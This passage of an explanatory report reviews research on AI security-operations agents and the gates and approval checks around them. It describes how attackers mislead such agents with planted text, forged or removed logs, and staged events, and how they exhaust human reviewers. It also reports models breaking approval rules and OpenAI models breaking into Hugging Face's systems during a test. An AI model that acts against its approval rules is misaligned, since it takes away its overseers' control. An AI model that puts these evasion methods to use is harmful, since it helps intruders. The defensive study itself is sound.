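Most of the improvement in triage comes from two hand-written rules. With only the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the wrong severity in 17.19 percent of cases. With only the text filter, it did so in 73.44 percent, which is worse than with no defence. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares think the filter destroyed useful context without limiting the decision.

The two rules match fixed words in the evidence. One sets the severity to critical when the evidence describes an administrator account used from places too far apart for one person, along with signs of access to mail, files or login tokens. The other sets it to high when the evidence describes an encoded command on a finance machine that can reach the payment system, even if this lowers the severity from critical.

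Both rules appear to fit the benchmark closely. Its triage cases include these two situations, and Dai and Guerra-Manzanares acknowledge that the rules' scope depends on the scenarios they tested. Another kind of intrusion would match neither rule, so the model's answer would be used even if planted text had corrupted it. The rules also can't distinguish a real attack from a provocation. An attacker with a stolen administrator account could generate genuine records that match the first rule, which would set the severity to critical regardless of the model's answer.

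Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote 12 more cases aimed at the known rules. GPT-5.4 handled 11 of them correctly without StateFence and all 12 with it. These attacks were too weak to reveal much about the rules, and the researchers did not refine them through repeated attempts against the model.

### Two source labels and one origin

StateFence blocks high-risk actions, which in its tests were isolating a machine and blocking an address, unless the model cites at least two distinct sources. This should stop a model from isolating a server because of a single planted note. However, the software only counts source identifiers. It doesn't check that either source supports the action, and it counts citations across the whole answer rather than for each action. A model could therefore meet the requirement by citing one relevant record and one irrelevant one.

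The model that proposes the isolation also selects the evidence it cites. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an agent certifies itself when it both acts and controls the evidence for its action. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares did not measure the two-source rule separately, so its contribution to StateFence's results is unknown.

Two sources with different identifiers can also trace back to one author. An attacker's false claim in a support ticket might reappear in an analyst's summary and again in the agent's memory of the case. These three sources are not independent, because the summary and the memory both rely on the ticket.

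Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that nobody can reliably detect this from the reports alone. Suppose a defender considers an intrusion as likely as not. It then receives two reports of one, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of an intrusion is 70 percent. If the sources make their mistakes independently, it is

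0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5 percent.

The defender receives the same two reports in both situations, so any single probability it assigns will be wrong by at least 7.2 percentage points in one of them.

Comparing the wording of reports is a poor substitute for knowing their origin. Bara had a small language model estimate the revenue of invented companies from short memos, then used software to group the model's reports by similarity. The average number of groups changed by about 1.4 when the reports were written differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of memos behind them changed fourfold.

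Treating such reports as independent made the combined estimates look far more precise than they were. Bara calculated ranges that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time. They contained it 94.0 percent of the time with one report, but only 26.3 percent of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, the ranges still contained it 92.7 percent of the time.

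A defender that recorded where each report came from could avoid much of this double counting. But Bara points out that separate recorded origins don't prove independence, because two sources may share a cause that nobody recorded. An attacker who stages the events behind both reports is one such cause.

Suppose the backup server's own sensor and the company's firewall both record the connection to the new storage service. If there was a 5 percent chance that the sensor's record was false, and the firewall independently gives the right answer 99 percent of the time, their agreement reduces that chance to about 0.05 percent. But the connection would have occurred whether an intruder was stealing files or an attacker was staging a theft, so the firewall's record provides no evidence about why it happened, and compromise is still exactly twice as likely as staging.

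A rule that requires two sources should therefore specify what the second source must establish. Before isolating the backup server, the defender needs evidence that would probably look different if someone had staged the events, such as the amount of data transferred out.

### HunterAgent: an attacker who forges or removes records

A second sensor is much more useful when the attacker tampers with the first sensor's records. *HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a system that reconstructs an attack from incomplete logs. A language model proposes a missing step, such as a program opening a network connection. A fixed program then searches the surviving records for a match, such as the same addresses and ports at nearly the same time. The system labels matched steps as verified and the rest as leads. If a reconstructed chain of steps depends too heavily on unverified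 ones, the system stops and reports insufficient evidence.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on a public recording of simulated attacks on 32 Windows machines, after suppressing 30 percent of the log evidence. They then added attackers who knew how the system worked. One forged network records, equal to 5 percent of a machine's network records for the day, so that false steps would find a match. Another suppressed some of the records that one monitoring channel keeps of programs starting. Precision here is the share of reconstructed links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the system found:

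| Additional attack | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| Forged network records | 81.7% | 80.4% |
| 30% of program-start records removed | 84.5% | 65.7% |
| 50% of program-start records removed | 80.8% | 47.2% |
| Forged network records and 30% removed | 76.1% | 60.4% |

The forged records hardly affected recall but lowered precision by 8.7 percentage points, raising the share of false links from about one in ten to nearly one in five. Removing records did more damage to recall. With half of the program-start records gone, HunterAgent reached its limit on unverified steps and stopped in 68.5 percent of investigations, up from 15.3 percent. Stopping is better than inventing a chain of events, but it still helps an intruder.

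Even with forged records in the logs, HunterAgent was much more accurate than an ordinary agent with equivalent search tools, whose precision was 46.0 percent before any forgery. Both agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the gap might be smaller with current models.

HunterAgent verifies a step if a single record in any surviving channel matches it, so one good forgery in such a channel can get a false step verified. Requiring matches in two channels would make this harder but would also leave more true steps unverified. Zhao and colleagues also assume that at least one channel survives outside the attacker's control. This was true even in the combined attack, because a separate log of activity on the machines remained intact. The results don't show what would happen if an attacker could forge records in every channel.

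HunterAgent would correctly verify the steps of a staged sequence, because they happened. It also assumes that the alert that starts the investigation is reliable. After a staged alert, it could produce an accurate history of the staged events, which a defender might mistake for proof of a compromise.

### PIPES: provenance and prior expectations

Provenance can be more useful when a defender also knows which claims each source has the authority to make. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must order from the highest-rated restaurant. Restaurants write their own descriptive tags, and one restaurant uses its tags to claim that the delivery platform has raised its rating to 4.9. The tags contain no command, but only the platform has the authority to make that claim.

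Before the agent reads a tool's response, PIPES checks whether each part contains the kind of content expected there and whether it contradicts a source with more authority. Untrusted content can still pass, so a restaurant's tags can describe its food. For fields with a stable purpose, developers specify the expected content and author in advance. For emails and web pages, which can contain almost anything, another language model uses the agent's recent actions to determine what to expect. For instance, if the agent opened its inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from another sender with a supposed GitHub code would fail.

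Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an attacker that could rewrite one part of a response up to ten times. After each failure, the attacker saw the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. These are the average attack success rates over six sets of tasks:

| Agent | No defence | PIPES |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.6% | 1.1% |

The agents' average performance on ordinary tasks did not fall. With Gemma, DRIFT was the best of the three other defences but still allowed about 11 percent of attacks on average. The test is demanding because the attacker could adapt to each defence, whereas the attacks on StateFence were mostly fixed in advance.

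However, the tasks involved food delivery, in-store services, travel, shopping, GitHub and daily life, and none used security logs. A similar check would probably catch an intruder who claimed in a task description that an administrator had approved the task, because a description can't establish approval. It might miss an intruder who described the task as a copy to a new supplier, because that kind of information belongs in a description. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES does not verify whether a claim is true.

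PIPES checks the format of numbers and similar fields, then treats them as trusted facts and compares the text against them. This is riskier with security evidence than with restaurant listings, because a restaurant would find it fairly hard to change its rating on a platform, while an intruder's own actions can determine the number of failed logins or bytes sent. The tests also used a version of PIPES that removes whatever fails the check, which in a log could discard evidence of an attack. It would be better for a defender to keep such content and attach a warning, which the design allows but the researchers did not test.

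The attacker in these tests controlled one part of one response, and Kariyappa and colleagues left coordinated changes to several parts for future work. A staged sequence does not need such changes. Each of the four records on the backup server would come from the expected source and contain the expected kind of information, so PIPES would have no basis for rejecting any of them.

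## Demanding more evidence for higher-impact actions

The four records from the backup server would pass checks on the origin of evidence. The defender still has only its earlier estimate of a 60 percent probability that an intruder is stealing files. Whether that is enough to isolate the server depends on how much harm would come from isolating it needlessly and from leaving it connected during a theft.

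### Setting the threshold by cost

Let *p* be the probability of compromise, *F* the cost of false containment, and *M* the cost of a missed attack, meaning the extra loss if the defender leaves an intruder alone. A defender that contains the machine is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. A defender that does nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Containment is the cheaper choice when

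*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that isolating a healthy backup server does 30 units of harm and missing a theft does 10. The probability of theft must then exceed 30/40, or 75 percent, to justify isolating the server, so an estimate of 60 percent is too low. If isolating a healthy laptop does only 1 unit of harm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the same estimate would justify isolating the laptop immediately.

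The defender also has milder options, such as blocking only the server's connection to the new storage service. Suppose this costs 1 unit if the server is healthy and prevents 6 of the 10 units of loss if an intruder is at work. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14 percent. These are the expected costs of each choice before and after the defender checks how much data left the server:

| Evidence | Probability of compromise | Do nothing | Block the connection | Isolate the server |
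|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four events only | 60% | 6.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |
| Large transfer | 79% | 7.9 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Small transfer | 19% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 24.3 |

Isolating a server is harder to justify when a milder action would work nearly as well. After a large transfer, the probability of compromise passes the 75 percent threshold for isolation, but the formula behind that threshold compares containment only with doing nothing. Isolation still has nearly twice the expected loss of blocking the connection. Compared with blocking, it loses 29 more units if the server is healthy and saves only 4 more if it is compromised, so the probability of compromise must exceed 29/33, or 88 percent, before isolation is the better choice.

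The block, the milder option, also depends less on guesses about the attacker. It passes its threshold at every prior probability of staging considered earlier, from zero to 2 percent. On the four events alone, isolation passes its 75 percent threshold only if that prior is below about 0.18 percent, and few organisations could estimate it that precisely.

Nobody can measure *F* and *M* exactly, but the decision depends only on their ratio. At 60 percent, isolation is better than doing nothing if *F* is less than one and a half times *M*. An attacker who stages the events may also increase *F* by choosing the worst moment for an outage. If a staged isolation did 60 units of harm instead of 30, the expected harm from isolating the server on the four events would rise from 12 to 21.

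The defender should not rate the impact of its own actions, since an attacker who could mislead it about the evidence might also mislead it about the impact. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that organisations classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also advises that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

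### A governor that limits impact

In *Autonomy in Check*, Ahmad, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a gate that limits how drastic an action can be and does not estimate the probability of compromise. A planner, which can be a set of rules or a language model, reads the telemetry and proposes one of six actions. A small fixed program called the governor checks the proposal. Another program carries out the action only if the governor has cryptographically signed it, so a misled planner cannot change the network by itself.

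Each action has an impact value. Monitoring and asking for human approval count as 0, returning to the last approved state as 1, limiting traffic as 2, sending traffic for closer inspection as 3, and isolating non-critical devices as 4. The governor applies five checks:

- The action must be on the list and have valid settings.
- It must not restrict protected traffic, such as patient alarms in a hospital, unless a policy expressly allows it.
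- It must leave enough network capacity for protected traffic.
- Enough time must have passed since the last approved action on the same target.
- Its impact must not exceed a limit that depends on the severity of the situation and on how uncertain the measurements are.

The limit in the last check is

max(1, 4 × severity × *c*(uncertainty)),

where severity and uncertainty both range from 0 to 1. The factor *c* is 1 while uncertainty is at most 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0 when uncertainty reaches 1. At an uncertainty of 0.6, *c* is 0.8. If severity is 0.9, the limit is 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88, which allows the governor to approve traffic limiting but not isolation. Other values give these results:

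| Severity | Uncertainty | Limit | Most drastic action allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.00 | Isolation |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.60 | Closer inspection |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.88 | Traffic limiting |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.44 | Return to last approved state |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.00 | Return to last approved state |

The formula permits isolation only when severity is at its maximum and uncertainty is no higher than 0.5. This very strict rule would suit a network where a false isolation does far more harm than a missed attack.

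The last row shows how an attacker could exploit the limit. The prototype calculates severity from dropped packets and from traffic waiting in queues. An attacker who copies files slowly hardly affects either. If severity stays at 0.2, the governor rejects every response stronger than a return to an earlier state, even if the planner has recognised the theft. Suppressing the severity signal therefore makes the planner less likely to detect an attack and also lowers the governor's limit. An attacker who wants to provoke isolation can raise the signal by flooding the network.

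Uncertainty gives little protection against a misleading sequence because it depends on how recent the measurements are and whether different sources agree. Staged events really happen, so sensors record them promptly and consistently, and uncertainty stays low.

### Three attacks on the governor

Ahmad and colleagues tested the governor on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer that connected three smaller devices to a university's 5G test network. The devices sent simulated alarms and routine data. The planner was either a set of rules or Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024.

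In the first attack, a script suppressed the alarm reports from two of the three devices before they reached the planner. Uncertainty rose to 0.6, which Ahmad and colleagues count as containment of the attack. This shows that the governor detects missing reports. But traffic was otherwise normal and severity stayed low, so the test did not show the governor correcting the response to a disguised severe attack. The governor couldn't have done so anyway, because its checks can only restrict the planner's actions, not require stronger ones. The rise in uncertainty could even help an intruder, because at 0.6 the limit is at most 3.2 and the governor would reject isolation however severe the attack became. The test also involved missing records, whereas a staged sequence leaves no records missing.

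The second attack was meant to keep the defender switching between policies. During each switch, the active policy briefly doesn't match the traffic, so an attacker can do damage without causing any single large error. The governor allows one change per target every half second. When a test program sent proposals at twice that rate, the governor rejected 149 of 300. The rule works as designed, but the program bypassed the planner, so the test does not show how easily an attacker on the network could make a planner change its choice of policy.

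Half a second would also be far too short a wait for a defender that isolates servers, since isolating a server breaks all its connections. But with a longer wait, an attacker could provoke a mild response and then start the real attack while the governor blocks further changes to that target.

The third attack sent bursts of traffic just after each approved change, before the new policy took full effect. The gap lasted 2.6 milliseconds on average and let through about 1,280 bytes. Ahmad and colleagues call this partial containment. By comparison, Microsoft's product isolated the QNET machine 26 seconds after the decision to do so, a gap about 10,000 times as long.

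Across the attacks, the governor admitted 86.9 percent of the rule-based planner's proposals and 48 percent of the language model's. These figures count proposals, so they don't show how much damage the governor prevented. The clearest benefit came in a run with no attack, where the governor rejected 38 of the language model's 51 proposals, including five that would have restricted protected traffic. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

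### Agent-Lock's limits on disruptive actions

The governor protects certain traffic regardless of the evidence, and Agent-Lock, the gate whose trust scores an attacker could build up over many incidents, protects critical machines in the same way. Addington puts login servers and other core systems in Tier 0, and Agent-Lock blocks any proposal from a language model to isolate or shut down a Tier-0 machine. It also treats any machine missing from the inventory as Tier 0.

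Other rules limit the combined effect of several actions. Each machine or account has a limit on disruptive actions in a given period. Agent-Lock blocks any sequence that would cut off the login system or the tools that monitor the network. If the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, Agent-Lock pages a person.

Addington tested the gate on 50 synthetic cases, each run five times. Twenty were real threats, 15 were harmless oddities, ten contained prompt injection, and five contained forged records that implicated the organisation's own machines. The agent ran on GPT-4. One comparison had no gate, and another checked only whether the agent's proposal had the right format:

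| Measure | No gate | Format check | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on harmless oddities | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action on injections or forged records | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock also refused 6 percent of valid actions, which seems worthwhile when most alerts are false. If 95 of every 100 alerts were harmless, the agent without a gate would take about 13 wrong actions per 100 alerts. Agent-Lock would prevent all of them but cause about one missed response in every 500 alerts.

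However, the zeros come from few cases. If repeated runs of the same case tend to have the same outcome, the injections and forged records amount to only 15 independent tests. A gate that failed in 18 percent of such cases would still have a one-in-20 chance of passing all 15. Only the five cases with forged records resemble an attempt to provoke false containment, and none used permitted events alone. The experiments tested only the checks on individual proposals, not the budgets or the rules about sequences.

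Another result is hard to reconcile with the table. When Addington switched off the check on the source of evidence, eight of the ten injections succeeded. That would be at least 53 percent of the 15 adversarial cases, far more than the 18 percent for the version that checked only the format.

### When many records are misleading

Addington proves that Agent-Lock never disrupts a Tier-0 machine, assuming that the attacker manipulates at most one log record per decision. A misleading sequence breaks that assumption, but the guarantee survives, because the rule never consults the logs. It depends on the inventory, on a complete list of disruptive actions, and on tools that do only what the gate expects. The other rules differ in what they rely on:

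| Rule | Relies on | Effect of many misleading records | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disruption of Tier-0 machines | Inventory | None | Hide on a Tier-0 machine |
| Access to login and monitoring tools | Map of connections | None if the map is accurate | Hide on a machine that links them |
| Budget of disruptive actions | Count of past actions | The cap still holds | Use up the budget before the real attack |
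| Page a person after several actions | Count of recent actions | The rule still works | Flood staff with requests |
| Require trusted evidence | Trust scores | The rule can fail | Cause real events that a trusted sensor records |

Misleading records can defeat only the rule that requires better evidence. The other rules limit the damage a misled defender can do, but they do not help it recognise deception.

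Even a strict rule protects a machine only from the actions its author anticipated. The sample code in Addington's paper never allows the defender to shut down or isolate a Tier-0 machine, but before blocking an internet address, it checks only how trustworthy the evidence is. An attacker might therefore get the defender to block a login server's address, which would have much the same effect as isolating the server. The rule about access to the login system should prevent this, so it is worth having both rules.

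An absolute ban is equivalent to a threshold of 100 percent. It makes sense if false isolation would be disastrous or if nobody trusts the defender's estimate of *p*. But an intruder on a login server can also do enormous damage, and the ban leaves the response entirely to people. Treating unknown machines as critical is riskier still, because an attacker who connects their own device to the network would get the same protection as a login server until somebody added the device to the inventory.

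### Approval rules and real incidents

Organisations can also write such rules into the language model's prompt. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, compared this with an outside check, using 200 real incidents from a SOC in the financial sector. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two response plans per incident, with and without the rules in the prompt. They could collect evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrators' passwords, block an outgoing address or restore a machine to service. Isolation and restoration required approval. These are the shares of plans that broke a rule:

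| Model | No rules in prompt | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text helped one model slightly and made the other much worse. The experiment does not establish why, but naming the restricted actions may have encouraged Claude to propose them. A fixed program then removed all 466 actions that needed approval but lacked it, without removing any step that the SOC's analysts had taken.

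The models seem to have recommended isolation almost automatically, even though only 35 of those 466 actions were isolations and the other 431 were restorations. Analysts had isolated a machine in 191 of the 200 incidents, and the models proposed isolation in about 94 percent of their plans for these. They also proposed it in 35 of 36 plans for the other nine incidents, though that is a small sample. Barnes similarly concluded that the models in OpenSec identified the real threat whenever they acted but lacked restraint. An outside gate is well suited to correcting that weakness.

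By the same measure, the analysts broke no rules, but this is little evidence of how careful they were, because Barbieri and colleagues had no approval logs and used the analysts' recorded tasks to infer that their isolations had been approved. No analyst in the sample had restored a machine, so every restoration a model proposed counted as a violation, even if a supervisor might have approved it. The incidents were ordinary, and nobody had staged evidence to mislead the models.

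### When a gate blocks the right response

*PocketAgents* shows the harm an overly strict gate can do. Its agents can only read telemetry, through a limited number of queries, and the software acts only on a final report that has the right format and requests a permitted action. Researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware-style attack with three models. In 13 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first prompt, when the attacker had infected one machine and stolen nothing. Each of the other five trials ended with seven infected machines and four stolen files.

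The agent decided against blocking in only one of those five. In the other four, the gate rejected its answer because the final report was missing. In one of those four, Claude 3.5 Haiku had written eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last message. The gate ignores earlier reports because the agent's conclusion may have changed since. That is reasonable, but the software could have prompted the agent again for the missing report instead of letting the attack continue.

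All 18 trials contained a real attack, so they don't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. *PocketAgents* also leaves misleading telemetry out of scope, although it notes that a misled agent could request only permitted actions. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) relies on the same limit and points out that US guidance for industrial control systems already restricts automated containment to actions that operators have vetted.

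A list of permitted actions would stop a misled agent from wiping a disk, but not from using a permitted block on the wrong address. *PocketAgents* suggests also requiring that the target appear in the telemetry the agent has read. The paper applied this check only after each run, and every blocked address passed. An attacker who stages a sequence of events makes sure that the target appears in the telemetry, so this requirement would not stop the block.

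### Choosing actions that staff can undo

*F* is lower if staff can quickly undo a mistake. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a defender that may take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a live session, and needs human authorisation to destroy a credential. With each action it proposes, the defender must include an undo script that an analyst can run with one click. It first tests the action on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server.

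The simulation can predict what isolating a machine would break, but it can't detect whether someone staged the evidence for isolating it. A script can reconnect the backup server, but it can't recover a night's missed backups or undo the damage if an attacker encrypted the company's files while the server was offline. The company should therefore calculate *F* from the likely damage before someone notices the mistake, even when undoing the action takes only a click.

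### Asking a person

Government guidance relies heavily on human approval for high-impact actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that agents should not take these actions without approval, and that they should stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on approval in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a test. It also said that organisations should give agents more autonomy only as they become more confident in them.

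Approval works only if the reviewer is attentive. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agent misuse. In 80 of them, users had automatically approved everything, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests per session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. By the three-hundredth routine request, a reviewer is likely to approve a malicious one without reading it, so requiring approval more often can make a system less safe. In *SOCpilot*, the checker removed restricted actions from the models' plans. Had it referred those actions to staff instead, 56 percent of the plans would have needed a decision, which would have strained the staff's attention.

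An attacker can also deliberately exhaust reviewers' attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries they will trust too readily. An attacker can tire reviewers with little effort by using permitted events to trigger as many requests as the gate will pass on.

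Even an attentive reviewer may be misled by the same records as the defender. An analyst who reads only the four records from the backup server adds no evidence by agreeing with the defender. The reviewer helps by knowing or finding out something that isn't in those records, for example by phoning the administrator on a known number.

The way the gate presents its request also matters. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the evidence. Combining the evidence into a summary of what the action would lead to was associated with a further reduction and faster decisions, although the size of that benefit was very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the summary also approved slightly fewer harmless requests. The experiment did not include wrong summaries, and the paper warns that a confident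 but mistaken one could mislead reviewers. If the defender has been misled, "isolate the server to stop a data theft" would be such a summary. A better request would also mention that the events may have been staged and list what isolation would break.

Organisations can measure whether their approvers notice such problems. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit proposals. It also suggests sending reviewers deliberately wrong proposals and using software to block the action if someone approves one. A SOC could base some of these test proposals on staged events that look genuine. The tests might also keep analysts in practice, since *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers can gradually lose the skills they need to judge an agent's work.

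### What an attacker gains from the delay

Waiting for an answer gives a real intruder more time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) says that automated response can match the speed of automated attacks, but that a badly configured system may isolate ordinary users or machines and disrupt services.

In the backup server example, if the theft would do its 10 units of damage evenly over an hour, an analyst who takes 15 minutes to answer lets 2.5 units of damage happen when the theft is real. At a 60 percent probability of compromise, the expected loss from the delay is 1.5 units. If the analyst then always makes the right choice, there is no further loss, and the total of 1.5 compares with 2.8 for blocking the connection without asking anyone. If the analyst is tired and approves every request, the total is 13.5, compared with 6 for doing nothing,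 because the company suffers the delay and then isolates a healthy server 40 percent of the time.

A faster attack can finish before even the best analyst responds. In three *PocketAgents* trials where the attacker succeeded completely, the whole simulation took less than four minutes on average, so a correct answer after 15 minutes would have come too late to prevent any damage.

The gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If it goes ahead with isolation, an attacker can stage the four events at night, when the analyst is asleep. If it cancels the response, a thief can work at night without being isolated. The government guidance tells an uncertain agent to stop, which means accepting the second risk.

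The defender can reduce both risks by blocking the new connection while it waits. During a 15-minute wait, the block would lower the expected harm of a real theft from 1.5 to 0.6 units and add at most 0.4 for disrupting a legitimate job. With a reliable analyst, the total would be at most 1.0. If nobody answers, the block can stay in place until morning, because a mistaken block does much less harm than a mistaken isolation. The thief may find another way to get the files out, so the defender should keep watching the server and ask again if the evidence changes.
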